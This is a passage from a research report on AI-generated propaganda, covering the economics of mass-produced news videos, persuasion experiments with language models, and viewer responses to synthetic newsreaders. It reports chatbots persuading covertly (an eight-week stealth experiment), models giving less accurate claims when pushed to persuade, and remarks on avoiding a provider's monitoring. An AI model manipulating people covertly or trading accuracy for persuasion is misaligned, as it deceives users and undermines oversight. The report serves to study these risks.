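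View counts also don't separate repeat viewers from new ones. About 110,000 people who each watched one Alberta video a day would produce 40 million views in a year. Public counts don't show where viewers live either. Of the 491 commenters who mentioned a location, most named somewhere in the United States, so many of the views may have come from people with no vote in Alberta. Ross and colleagues warn that this sample is tiny and easy to manipulate.

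Some views come from bots, as they probably did for Operation Overload, but the share is hard to estimate. When researchers at NATO StratCom COE bought fake comments on advertisements, they received 340% of the expected number on Instagram, about 21% on YouTube and none on TikTok. This suggests that YouTube and TikTok are harder to manipulate than Instagram, but fake views may be easier to deliver than fake comments.

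Commercial operators have less reason than state contractors to buy fake views. Advertisers want real viewers, and platforms try not to pay for bot views, whereas a contractor may only need a high view count to put in a report. A commercial operator might still buy some early views, hoping the platform will then recommend the video to real people.

The best evidence of a genuine audience comes from *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026). Tani found an internal dashboard for a group of YouTube channels that attacked Democratic politicians. It showed that 85% of one channel's viewers were American, 80% were male and 80% were over 55, with similar figures for three other channels. Riddance AI, which tracks AI-made content, examined the comments and thought most came from real people. The wider network had over 45 million views.

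### How cheap videos make money

Platforms recommend videos that people seem likely to watch, including videos from accounts they do not follow. The TikTok accounts in Steel's network got about 18 million plays with about 30,500 followers registered in Canada or the United States, who made up most of their following. Followers alone could not plausibly have produced that many plays. An operator can therefore start on TikTok without an audience, which is much harder on X.

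YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that qualify. DFRLab saw advertisements on the 26 channels' videos but could not tell whether the operators received any of the money. Channel owners find Western audiences especially attractive because they believe these audiences bring in more advertising revenue, according to DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025). Advertisers may not know what they are paying for. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) found advertisements from Canadian public bodies and companies on a foreign-run network of Facebook pages, where 54% of the posts checked were false or unsupported.

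Revenue per view is uncertain. Pixel Envy's *Dutch Broadcaster Confirms Identity of Someone Running an Alberta Separatist YouTube Channel* used an online calculator to estimate that the largest Alberta channel earned between $3,960 and $63,360 a year from about 44,000 views a day. That is $0.25 to $4 per thousand views.

*The Trouble When Fact-Checking is In English and Social Media Isn’t* (2026), a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, puts the cost of an automated 20-minute video in Chinese at $1 to $2, or 5 to 10 cents a minute, compared with the $3.80 a minute estimated earlier for avatar video. The difference is plausible because many of these videos combine a synthetic voice with old footage, with no presenter.

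If a video costs c dollars, attracts V thousand views on average and earns r dollars per thousand, then

expected profit per video = rV − c

A hypothetical channel makes 100 videos that cost $1.50 each and earn $1 per thousand views. If 95 of them get 500 views each, four get 20,000 each and one gets 500,000, the batch costs $150 and earns $627.50, for a profit of $477.50. The 95 least-viewed videos lose $1 each, and without the one hit, the other 99 would lose $21 in total.

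An operator who makes more videos is more likely to get at least one hit, although the expected profit per video stays the same. If each video independently has a 1% chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one is 18% with 20 videos and 95% with 300. Real videos are not independent, because a platform can demote a whole channel at once. Spreading the videos over many channels reduces this risk and gives the same script several chances. DFRLab found three Canadian channels that posted versions of one script within a few days, and the most successful version got 220,000 views.

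View and subscriber counts vary widely. In the Canadian part of the network that New Geopolitics studied, most videos had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, but a few approached a million. The 26 channels that DFRLab studied included one with 13 subscribers and one with more than a million.

Not every account earns money from its views. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program requires at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, according to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation. The Singapore accounts averaged about 100,000 views each in nine months, so a typical one would have earned nothing from the programme. Their operators may have had a political aim or hoped that a few accounts would become popular. RSIS suggests that such operators might also be building loyal audiences to exploit in future scams.

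In July 2025 YouTube introduced stricter rules on mass-produced videos. Ross and colleagues suspect this is why some of the Alberta channels began using human narrators. Riddance likewise thought the anti-Democratic channels had hired actors to avoid YouTube's AI labels. Tani linked those channels to the company Virelox, which offered hosts $26 a video in one advertisement. By the earlier estimate, an avatar would cost more than $26 for any video longer than about seven minutes, but that estimate includes time for checking, which a human-hosted video also needs. Virelox described itself as an independent publisher and said it used no synthetic presenters.

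Operators of supposed news channels could reach very large audiences before these AI tools existed. DFRLab's earlier study, *Inauthentic YouTube channels spam partisan content from fringe sites*, described at least 15 such channels and a Bosnian voice actor. One channel had over 102 million views. AI has probably made these channels cheaper and more numerous.

### Why state networks seem to do worse

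Volume explains much of the gap. Commercial operators are also free to choose their subjects, whereas a contractor paid to promote Russia cannot switch sides when views fall. Several of the channels DFRLab examined covered Armenia and Azerbaijan in the summer of 2025, then switched to Ukraine and American politics. In the network that Tani investigated, an actor known as Felmon hosted an anti-Trump channel and, after it lost momentum, reappeared on a pro-Trump one.

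State-linked operators sometimes do well when they choose popular subjects. A Spamouflage account posing as an American got 1.5 million views for a video mocking Joe Biden, according to Fortune (2024). The video's focus on American politics rather than China's achievements probably helped. But videos with a consistent message can also draw an ordinary audience. The Singapore videos promoted a pro-Chinese view for nine months and still did slightly better per video than Stop News.

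Commercial operators are persistent as well. The founder of Virelox wrote that he had lost 95% of his channels in January, but by April he claimed to be running more than 106. State operators also replace lost accounts, so persistence probably matters less than how long each account survives.

Platforms seem to leave commercial channels up for longer than state-backed ones. When DFRLab published its study, 23 of the 26 channels were still active. All of Steel's accounts were active a week after data collection ended, and only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage had TikTok's AI label. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, the Canadian research group that exposed the Alberta channels, says they came down after considerable press attention. A platform has a clear reason to remove a network once it attributes that network to a foreign government. It is harder to decide whether to remove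 a partisan channel that exaggerates real news, and the channel may also be bringing in advertising revenue.

The comparison is biased too, because researchers tend to notice commercial networks when they become popular. Ross and colleagues, for instance, began with the Canadian Reporter, a channel with over 15 million views, and searched for others with similar titles. Investigators who track Spamouflage, however, record its videos even if nobody watches them. The evidence therefore includes many failed state campaigns but few commercial channels that failed completely.

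The labels add another bias, because a successful state network that nobody has attributed would appear in the table as "unknown". If a government turned out to be behind the cloned influencers, the best results known for states would look much better. The evidence supports the claim that identified state networks have smaller audiences than prominent commercial ones, but not the stronger claim that states are worse at attracting viewers.

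### Whether a state could copy, buy or hire these channels

A state could easily copy the method. The cloned influencers' 108 videos a day exceed the 90 clips a month that the Social Design Agency planned for its French "AI News" project. The co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that runs synthetic influencers, told The New York Times that a post with a pro-Trump avatar probably costs $1 to $3. At that price, Steel's 3,201 videos would have cost $3,200 to $9,600, or 14 to 43 cents per thousand plays. The NATO centre's team paid about 72 cents per thousand views for advertising. Mass production can therefore compete with advertising on price, though this calculation leaves out the cost of accounts and supervision. Advertisers can also choose who sees their videos.

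New Geopolitics compares the 29 channels it studied to Shadow Play, an earlier operation linked to China that YouTube took down in 2023 and 2024. The paper found no conclusive evidence that a state was behind the newer channels. One of its hypotheses is that the operators are using popular topics to build an audience to which they could later show propaganda, though nobody has yet seen these channels make that switch.

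States can also buy accounts. Graphika's *PuppetMaster* traced Facebook accounts used by Spamouflage to a seller in Bangladesh. Ross and colleagues say operators of inauthentic channels often buy old accounts and rebrand them. However, a new name and subject may drive away the existing audience, and no government is publicly known to have bought a successful AI news channel.

Hiring a contractor may be the easiest option. Doublespeed's co-founder said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all asked for its services. The company turned them down, he said, but many others accept such contracts. Advance UK, a far-right British party, paid the group behind an AI-generated rapper to make campaign material, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the AI rapper funded by a far-right party* (2026). A foreign government could buy similar work through a broker. An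 actor on the anti-Democratic channels told Semafor, which published Tani's investigation, that he did not know who was paying him, so questioning the presenters might not reveal the customer.

Sometimes a state may not need to pay at all. Ross and colleagues point out that Tenet Media, an American company secretly funded by Russia, had 15 million YouTube views in a year, compared with the Alberta channels' total of 40 million. A government that wanted to see Canada divided would have got the Alberta channels' views for nothing. It could not have relied on them, though, since the operators were free to switch subjects as soon as another paid better. During the study, some similar channels deleted their political videos and switched to true crime.

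## Whether AI-written propaganda persuades

To find out whether a video or article changed anyone's mind, researchers have to survey people who have seen it and compare their answers with those of people who haven't, because view counts don't measure persuasion. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Generative propaganda*, using articles from DCWeekly, a Russian-backed website whose operators began rewriting stories with AI on 20 September 2023.

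### DCWeekly before and after AI

DCWeekly posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Its operators used it to plant false stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of the US Congress, repeated the claim that President Zelensky had bought several luxury yachts. Most of the site's other articles were probably filler to make it look like a working newspaper.

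Until September 2023 the operators copied this filler almost word for word, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. They then had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Wack and colleagues could date the change because search engines no longer found the site's wording elsewhere, although the facts, quotations and pictures often still matched an article published elsewhere that day. The operators also left some of the model's notes in the text, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump.

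The researchers compared articles from before and after the switch, using all 22,889 that the site published between April and November 2023. Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published less in the two months before the switch, so they used the earlier, busier months as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

AI may have contributed to this rise by saving time in choosing stories, since the leaked notes show a model scoring source articles for importance. Faster writing can't explain the rise, because the operators had previously copied and pasted their articles. They may also have hired more people or just decided to publish more, and nobody outside the operation knows what it cost.

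The range of topics seemed to widen too. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and measured the spread by entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic has an entropy of zero, and entropy rises as an article is spread across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but it measures the mix of topics within articles. A site that covered all 28 topics equally, but only one per article, would score zero, so the increase is weak evidence that the site as a whole covered more topics.

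A second test compared articles from June and October 2023, using software that scored each one from 0 to 1 on whether it mentioned a subject. The average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. The Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October could have caused some of this, but both increases remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The site's content clearly changed, though the operators may not have planned it.

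To measure persuasion, the researchers picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, showed them to American adults, and analyzed responses from 880 of them. Respondents rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods raised agreement substantially. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings were almost identical for the two periods.

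GPT-3's rewrites thus seem to have been about as persuasive as the original articles. Because GPT-3 worked from professional material, this doesn't show that it could have written equally persuasive articles from scratch. The sample was also small, at ten articles per period, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

The study can't isolate the effect of AI, because the operators changed their sources at the same time and may have made other changes that outsiders can't see. It also doesn't measure real readership, so it can't serve as the before-and-after test proposed earlier. The yacht story did reach a large audience, but the operators had invented it for that purpose, so we can infer little from its success about the rewritten filler.

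### The same claims written by people and by GPT-3

An earlier experiment avoided the problem of changing sources by comparing human and AI articles that argued the same claims. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six short articles from real covert campaigns, probably aligned with Iran or Russia. For each, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the main point and three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. They kept three AI versions of each article.

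A total of 8,221 American adults took part in December 2021. Each rated four of the claims without reading about them, then read articles on the other two and rated those. The table gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed.

| What respondents had read | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the claim | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, all versions | 43.5% |
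| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from an edited prompt | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from an edited prompt | 52.7% |

GPT-3's unedited articles were slightly less persuasive than the originals. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a person discarded the two articles that didn't make the intended claim. Stating the claim clearly in the prompt and correcting the English in its examples worked about as well.

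The last row overstates the AI's persuasiveness. The "best" version was the one that persuaded the most respondents, which an operator could not know before publishing it. Choosing the highest of three results also inflates the score by chance, and the human propagandists had only one article per claim. An operator could get some of the benefit of choosing among versions by testing several on a small audience first.

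The experiment also gives a rough figure for the usable rate in Musser's cost model. Of the 18 articles from the unedited prompt, 16 (89%) made the intended point, far above the average break-even rate of 25%. The researchers had already thrown out articles that were too long or too short, so the true rate was somewhat lower. But GPT-3 is very old by current standards, and writing quality has probably not been propagandists' main obstacle for years.

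The increase of about 20 points would probably have been smaller for claims about familiar subjects. Many of the claims were obscure, such as one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the wall on the US border with Mexico. Most respondents had probably never considered this, and an article stating it as fact gave them a reason to agree. They also answered straight after reading.

### Newer models and conversations

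AI-written messages can also shift opinions on familiar subjects. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in three experiments with 4,829 people, on policies including a carbon tax and an assault weapons ban. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reviews the wider research and concludes that AI content can influence beliefs at least as well as people without special expertise can.

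The largest experiments have tested conversations with AI models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Some participants instead read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than its message, and conversations with GPT-4.5 were 52% more persuasive than its message. These figures imply that a message moved average agreement by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation by about 10.

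The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while most people can read a 200-word message in about a minute. The message therefore achieved about 70% of the effect in a small fraction of the time, which matters to an operator who can barely get anyone's attention. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for conversation over a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues' result is more convincing because of the size of their sample, but dialogue is at most a moderate improvement on a good article.

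The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with factual claims, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points in total. Telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%, which would give a propagandist little reason to avoid the technique.

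Hackenburg and colleagues also raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, matching one version of GPT-4o. The small model wrote at least 12 candidates for each reply, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This suggests that operators could get strong results from models that no company monitors. But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on over 56,000 conversations with measured changes of opinion. A covert operator would struggle to collect such data and would need a substitute for GPT-4o to avoid OpenAI's monitoring.

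Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage came from how much information it gave. It wrote about 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Much of the advantage would therefore probably disappear in a post on X or a one-minute news script, which has room for only a few claims. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims, which persuaded them about as much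 as true ones.

Conversations can change behaviour as well. In the same project, AI raised donations to Save the Children from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for experienced charity canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizeable effects on political behaviour. But giving away part of a small bonus is easy, and changing someone's vote may be much harder.

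### Video compared with dialogue

The most relevant comparison for synthetic presenters is between a chatbot and a video. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested how much each raised support for letting immigrants living in the United States illegally pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were as persuasive as a newer Claude model.

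Later models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. Four chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate on the same policy.

These results show that a minute of video can move opinion a good deal if people watch it. The people in the videos were real, however, so the results don't show how well an artificial newsreader would do, which depends partly on whether viewers trust it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that research on political messages has found only a small advantage for video over text, so adding a presenter to a script may do little to make it more convincing. The presenter's main value may be in getting people to stop scrolling.

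### How long the effects last

Most of the change fades within weeks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In Chen and colleagues' study, the effects of the chatbot and the teacher's video both fell from about 13 points to 5 after five weeks.

The longest follow-up, in the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, took place five to ten months later. By then, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. An operator who wants to influence an election would have to reach people shortly before it or keep reaching them. It is unclear how much repetition helps.

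### The difference between a survey and a feed

All these experiments used forced exposure, in which researchers showed people the material and usually paid them for their attention. In a feed, most people never see a given item, and many who do scroll past it. Those who stop to read it may already agree with it, and they will also see other posts, some of which contradict it.

Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of the effect in their 2025 experiments would remain if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers couldn't skip. The median guess was 14%, but the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. An ordinary post in a feed is easier to ignore, so its share could well be lower.

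Getting people to talk to a chatbot is even harder. The same researchers paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisements, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

They estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video. But they assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive outside the survey and only 1% of the video's. If 14% of the video's effect survived, which was the experts' median estimate, the video would cost about $7 per voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot raises its cost to between $340 and $530. The ranking therefore depends on a guess about how much of each effect survives, and video advertising may be much cheaper.

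The best direct measurement of the gap comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

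The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's opinions vary), and the single conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would correspond to a shift of about 1 percentage point and the conversation to about 21, though the eight-week effect could easily be zero.

Lack of exposure was part of the reason. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If that 40% were unaffected, the average effect on the other 60% was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034/0.60). This is still only a sixth of the effect of the single conversation, so the small effect was due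 more to passing remarks being weak than to people not seeing them.

Most propagandists don't control a popular chatbot, so the experiment does not directly test their methods. But an item in a feed is more like a passing remark than a 14-minute debate, which is a good reason to treat the large effects in surveys as upper limits.

### Multiplying the effect by the audience

The influence of an item depends on how many people see it as well as on how persuasive it is. A simple estimate is:

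extra people who agree = R × e × f × k

R is the number of real people who see the item, e is its effect in a survey, f is the share of that effect that remains in ordinary conditions, and k is the share that lasts until the date that matters.

Suppose an article raises agreement by 8 percentage points in a survey, and 5,000 people see it. If the whole effect carried over, 400 more people would agree with its claim. If 14% of it carried over, the experts' median, 56 more would agree, and if 40% of that change lasted a month, about 22 would still agree then. In a country of 50 million adults, 56 people are about one in 900,000.

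| Article | People who see it | Survey effect | Extra people who agree | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,000 | 8 points | 56 | 22 |
| Twice as persuasive | 5,000 | 16 points | 112 | 45 |
| A hundred times the audience | 500,000 | 8 points | 5,600 | 2,240 |

The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that, in general, online messages vary far more in reach than in persuasiveness. Popular items often reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical ones. Doubling an article's persuasiveness would be a remarkable achievement, and the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times more persuasive than average.

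In the DCWeekly study, the articles were about as persuasive with AI as without it. Any gain in influence therefore had to come from more readers, and readership may not have grown as fast as output. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news even if AI use is widespread.

A channel with a large audience could have more effect. The anti-Labour YouTube channels described earlier drew almost 1.2 billion views in 2025. If those views came from 5 million British adults, and the same 8 points and 14% applied to each person, about 56,000 people would have changed their minds, or roughly one in a thousand of all British adults. Watching dozens of videos might have a larger effect than watching one, but many of the viewers probably disliked Labour already. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, which surveyed participants weekly, the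 effect did not clearly grow over the eight weeks, though the dose was small.

A small audience can also matter if it is concentrated. If the 5,000 people who saw the article all lived in a district with 50,000 voters, the 56 who changed their minds about the claim would make up about 0.1% of its voters. That could decide a very close local race if they also changed their votes.

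## How viewers respond to artificial presenters

The persuasive videos described above showed real people. To test the effect of an artificial newsreader, researchers show one group a bulletin with a human presenter and another group the same bulletin with a synthetic one. This comparison can mix up two effects, because viewers may dislike a stiff face or flat voice, or they may dislike knowing that the presenter is artificial. A broadcaster that labels its avatar faces both problems, while a covert operator mainly faces the first, at least until someone exposes the fake.

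Separating the two effects properly would take four groups of viewers, with each presenter described as human to one group and as artificial to another. The experiments below cover only parts of that design.

### The same script with a different newsreader

The most relevant recent experiments come from China and are reported in *Digital anchors vs. human anchors* (Chen, Zeng and Qiu, 2025). The researchers recruited 839 adults online and showed them videos about the government's measures against plastic pollution. Participants rated their support for the policy on a seven-point scale, based on how beneficial they found it and how willing they were to comply with it and recommend it. In the first experiment, with 128 people, support averaged 5.89 after a human newsreader and 4.21 after an avatar.

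This difference of about three standard deviations is suspiciously large. It means that the average viewer of the human newsreader gave a higher rating than more than 99% of the avatar's viewers. By comparison, in Velez and colleagues' chatbot experiment, a conversation designed to change people's minds shifted their views by only 0.36 standard deviations.

The second experiment, with 241 people, compared a human presenter with a crude two-dimensional avatar and a more lifelike three-dimensional one. The third, with 470 people, also varied the credibility of an endorsement that came with the video. The researchers measured how close viewers felt to the presenter by asking whether the broadcast seemed natural, was easy to take in and resonated with them.

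| Presenter | Support for the policy | Closeness | Closeness with a weak endorsement | Closeness with a strong endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.09 | 5.75 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
| Lifelike avatar | 5.32 | 5.59 | 4.45 | 5.86 |
| Crude avatar | 3.92 | 2.93 | 2.10 | 2.74 |

The first two columns of figures come from the second experiment and the last two from the third. The lifelike avatar closed about two-thirds of the gap in policy support between the crude avatar and the human. It almost matched the human on closeness, though in the third experiment only with a strong endorsement. An avatar on an official channel that viewers already trust may therefore lose little compared with a human presenter, while an invented newsreader on an unknown channel starts at a disadvantage.

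The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The paper describes statistical analyses that require four and eight groups, but the experiments had three and six. Nearly nine in ten participants were aged 21 to 40, and plastic pollution is a fairly uncontroversial subject.

Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro's *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors* found no clear difference in viewers' trust between an AI presenter and a human one. In the study, 152 people watched a video with the AI presenter and 154 watched an otherwise identical video with the human. However, the first group also read about a technology for personalising news. If that description appealed to them, it could have hidden a loss of trust caused by the avatar.

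An older American experiment, *Man vs. machine* (Kim, Xu and Merrill, 2022), tested voices alone. In it, 146 students listened to radio advice on preparing for severe weather, read either by a professional newscaster or by "Samantha", a stock voice on Apple computers. The students found the human more credible but were about equally willing to act on the advice. Results for Samantha are a poor guide to the cloned voices of 2026, and a sample this small could easily miss a modest difference in intentions. Still, people who find a voice less credible don't necessarily ignore the message.

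### Memory and the wish to keep watching

Evidence on memory is thinner. *AI 新闻主播的社交线索研究* (Li, Zeng and Xiao, 2025) reviews 76 studies, about half of them in Chinese, and cites a 2024 experiment by Liu and colleagues in which human newsreaders still did better than artificial ones on both liking and memory.

In *AI voices reduce cognitive activity?*, Gong (2023) recorded the brain activity of 30 people in China while they listened to 30-second news clips. Human voices produced a stronger response than AI voices, including in signals that Gong links to understanding speech and holding it in working memory. Brain activity is only an indirect measure of what people will remember, and each voice had only about 15 listeners.

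*What Do You Think of AI?* (Xue, Li and Jin, 2022) tested eight versions of a 35-second news item on 200 people in China in April 2021. Some versions used Xinhua's doubles of real newsreaders and others used Japanese-style cartoon characters. Viewers were most attracted to a female cartoon character with a natural voice, and the more attractive they found a presenter, the more they wanted to watch. But the natural voices were recordings of professional newsreaders from Shanghai television, so the favourite presenter was only partly artificial. The experiment had no fully human presenter for comparison.

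Small mistakes can distract viewers from the news. Li and colleagues describe a study of Alice, an AI newsreader introduced in Zimbabwe in 2023. Viewers paid more attention to its mispronunciation of local words than to its reports, and they assumed Alice was Western. Operators who use cheap translation to reach countries they don't know may have the same problem.

Software lets an operator give each audience a different newsreader. In a study described by the Reynolds Journalism Institute, most young adults who specified a presenter's gender chose their own, and most who mentioned race or ethnicity also wanted a match. One participant said they would trust someone of the same background more. It is unclear whether viewers would respond the same way to a face an operator had picked for them. In the conversation experiments described earlier, tailoring the argument to the individual barely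 made it more persuasive.

Most of the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed measured reactions to a short clip, so they provide little evidence about whether people would watch the same avatar every evening, once the novelty has worn off and any irritating habits have become familiar.

### Whether more lifelike avatars close the gap

A figure that looks almost human can be more unsettling than an obvious cartoon, an effect known as the uncanny valley. *Research on the uncanny valley effect in artificial intelligence news anchors* (2024) found that AI newsreaders produced this effect because viewers noticed small defects and felt uneasy. The preference for cartoons in Xue and colleagues' experiment fits this finding.

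Baake, Schmitt and Metag, in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, found the opposite with avatars that explained science. Their 491 participants trusted the more realistic ones more. Both results could be right if the avatars in the second experiment had fewer of the defects that bother people. But explaining science is different from reading the news, and the studies used different faces and questions, so they don't show a clear trend over time.

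Six avatars presented Hangzhou's news in 2025, and the newsreader Han Rubing told Sixth Tone that you could barely tell them from the originals. Che Youlu, an editor at Beijing's city broadcaster, thought that people in the profession, a minority of viewers, could still hear that the voice was not real.

Newer avatars have probably closed most of the gap with human presenters for routine bulletins. In the research Li and colleagues reviewed, viewers of round-the-clock news cared more about clear speech than expressions and gestures, but they objected to avatars in stories that called for sympathy. The remaining gap may therefore matter more for a report on a massacre than for one on trade figures.

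Operators can adjust an avatar cheaply. Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasiveness of virtual news anchors*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,365 people. Faster speech made avatars more persuasive, gestures helped only male avatars, and formal clothes made no significant difference. The experiments compared avatars with each other, so they don't show whether a well-tuned avatar can be more persuasive than a human presenter.

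If viewers can't tell an avatar from a person, its face and voice no longer put it at a disadvantage. Any remaining difference in how viewers respond must come from what they know or suspect about it.

### The effect of being told

Most experiments on disclosure use written news. In *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang combined 30 experiments and found that attributing news to a machine made it seem slightly less credible. The effect is much smaller than the penalty Chen, Zeng and Qiu found for a crude avatar, though comparing text with video is risky.

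The penalty may arise partly because people assume that an AI label means AI did everything. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (2024) cites an experiment in which this assumption led people to distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by humans. Hunan Economic Television's viewers made the same assumption about its two avatars.

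In *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, a byline that mentioned AI from the start had no significant effect on credibility, but telling people afterwards that the article had concealed its use of AI made both the article and its source seem less credible. These results are preliminary and concern text, but they suggest that hiding an avatar is riskier for a broadcaster than announcing it.

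Labeling a presenter as AI might even help state media, because some people assume that machines are objective and have no ideology, which researchers call the machine heuristic. That assumption would be wrong for a Xinhua avatar, since people at the state news agency decide what it reads. *AI anchors as transmitters of public diplomacy*, a conference paper from July 2025, proposes to test whether labels have this effect by showing Americans Xinhua's AI presenters with and without one. It also notes that Xinhua does not always label them clearly, despite the publicity at their launch.

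There is some evidence of misplaced trust. In *Voices of Authority?!* (2026), 60 people listened to the same AI-generated educational podcast, and those who knew that AI had made it felt less need to check its facts. Duan and Qiu (2022) found that people in China viewed AI video news about the pandemic more favourably than news written by human journalists. The first study is very small, and the second concerns data-heavy reports, which may seem especially suited to a machine. Neither shows that viewers would trust an avatar on a disputed political subject.

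### What viewers say and what they watch

In the 2024 *Digital News Report* from the University of Oxford's Reuters Institute, 52% of Americans and 63% of Britons said they would be uncomfortable with news produced mostly by AI, according to IBC. They were more comfortable with AI in supporting tasks such as transcription and translation. Trust rose with the amount of human oversight in a later survey by the institute of about 12,000 adults in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States (LaPierre, 2025).

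These questions are only indirectly about presenters. A person might object to news "produced mostly by AI" but not mind an avatar that reads a journalist's script, or might accept AI translation but still dislike an artificial face.

The Reuters Institute's survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (2026) gives some idea of how people use AI for news. The share who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Among active users, 44% trust AI-generated news, so many use it without saying they trust it. Only 4% regularly click through to the original sources.

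Discomfort with artificial presenters may not predict whether people watch them. Even if 63% of a country's adults dislike AI news, the other 37% could give a channel a very large audience. People also can't avoid a synthetic presenter they haven't recognised, and videos in a feed start playing before they decide whether to watch. Quality may also matter less than expected. In a Swiss experiment with 599 people, *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement* found that willingness to read AI-generated news did not depend on how good people thought it was.

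But stated dislike still matters. People complained about the Hawaiian newspaper's AI news show and mostly didn't watch it. *Audience evaluations of news videos made with various levels of automation* (Thurman, Stares and Koliska, 2024) tested the reactions of 4,200 British news consumers to actual videos. According to Lacroix's summary for City, University of London, they liked highly automated videos less than human-made ones, but liked automated videos about as much when a person had edited them. Viewers may mind the careless work that often comes with AI more than the AI itself.

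Viewing figures would be more informative than further surveys. *The Impact of AI Anchor News* (Chae and Kim, 2024) set out to compare these figures for programmes with AI and human presenters, but the conference abstract gives no results.

### Creators who want viewers to notice the AI

An operator doesn't always need viewers to believe a fake is real. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections for *Generative Propaganda*, a different study from the DCWeekly one of the same name. The 35 in Taiwan were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, while the 37 in India also included creators, such as influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

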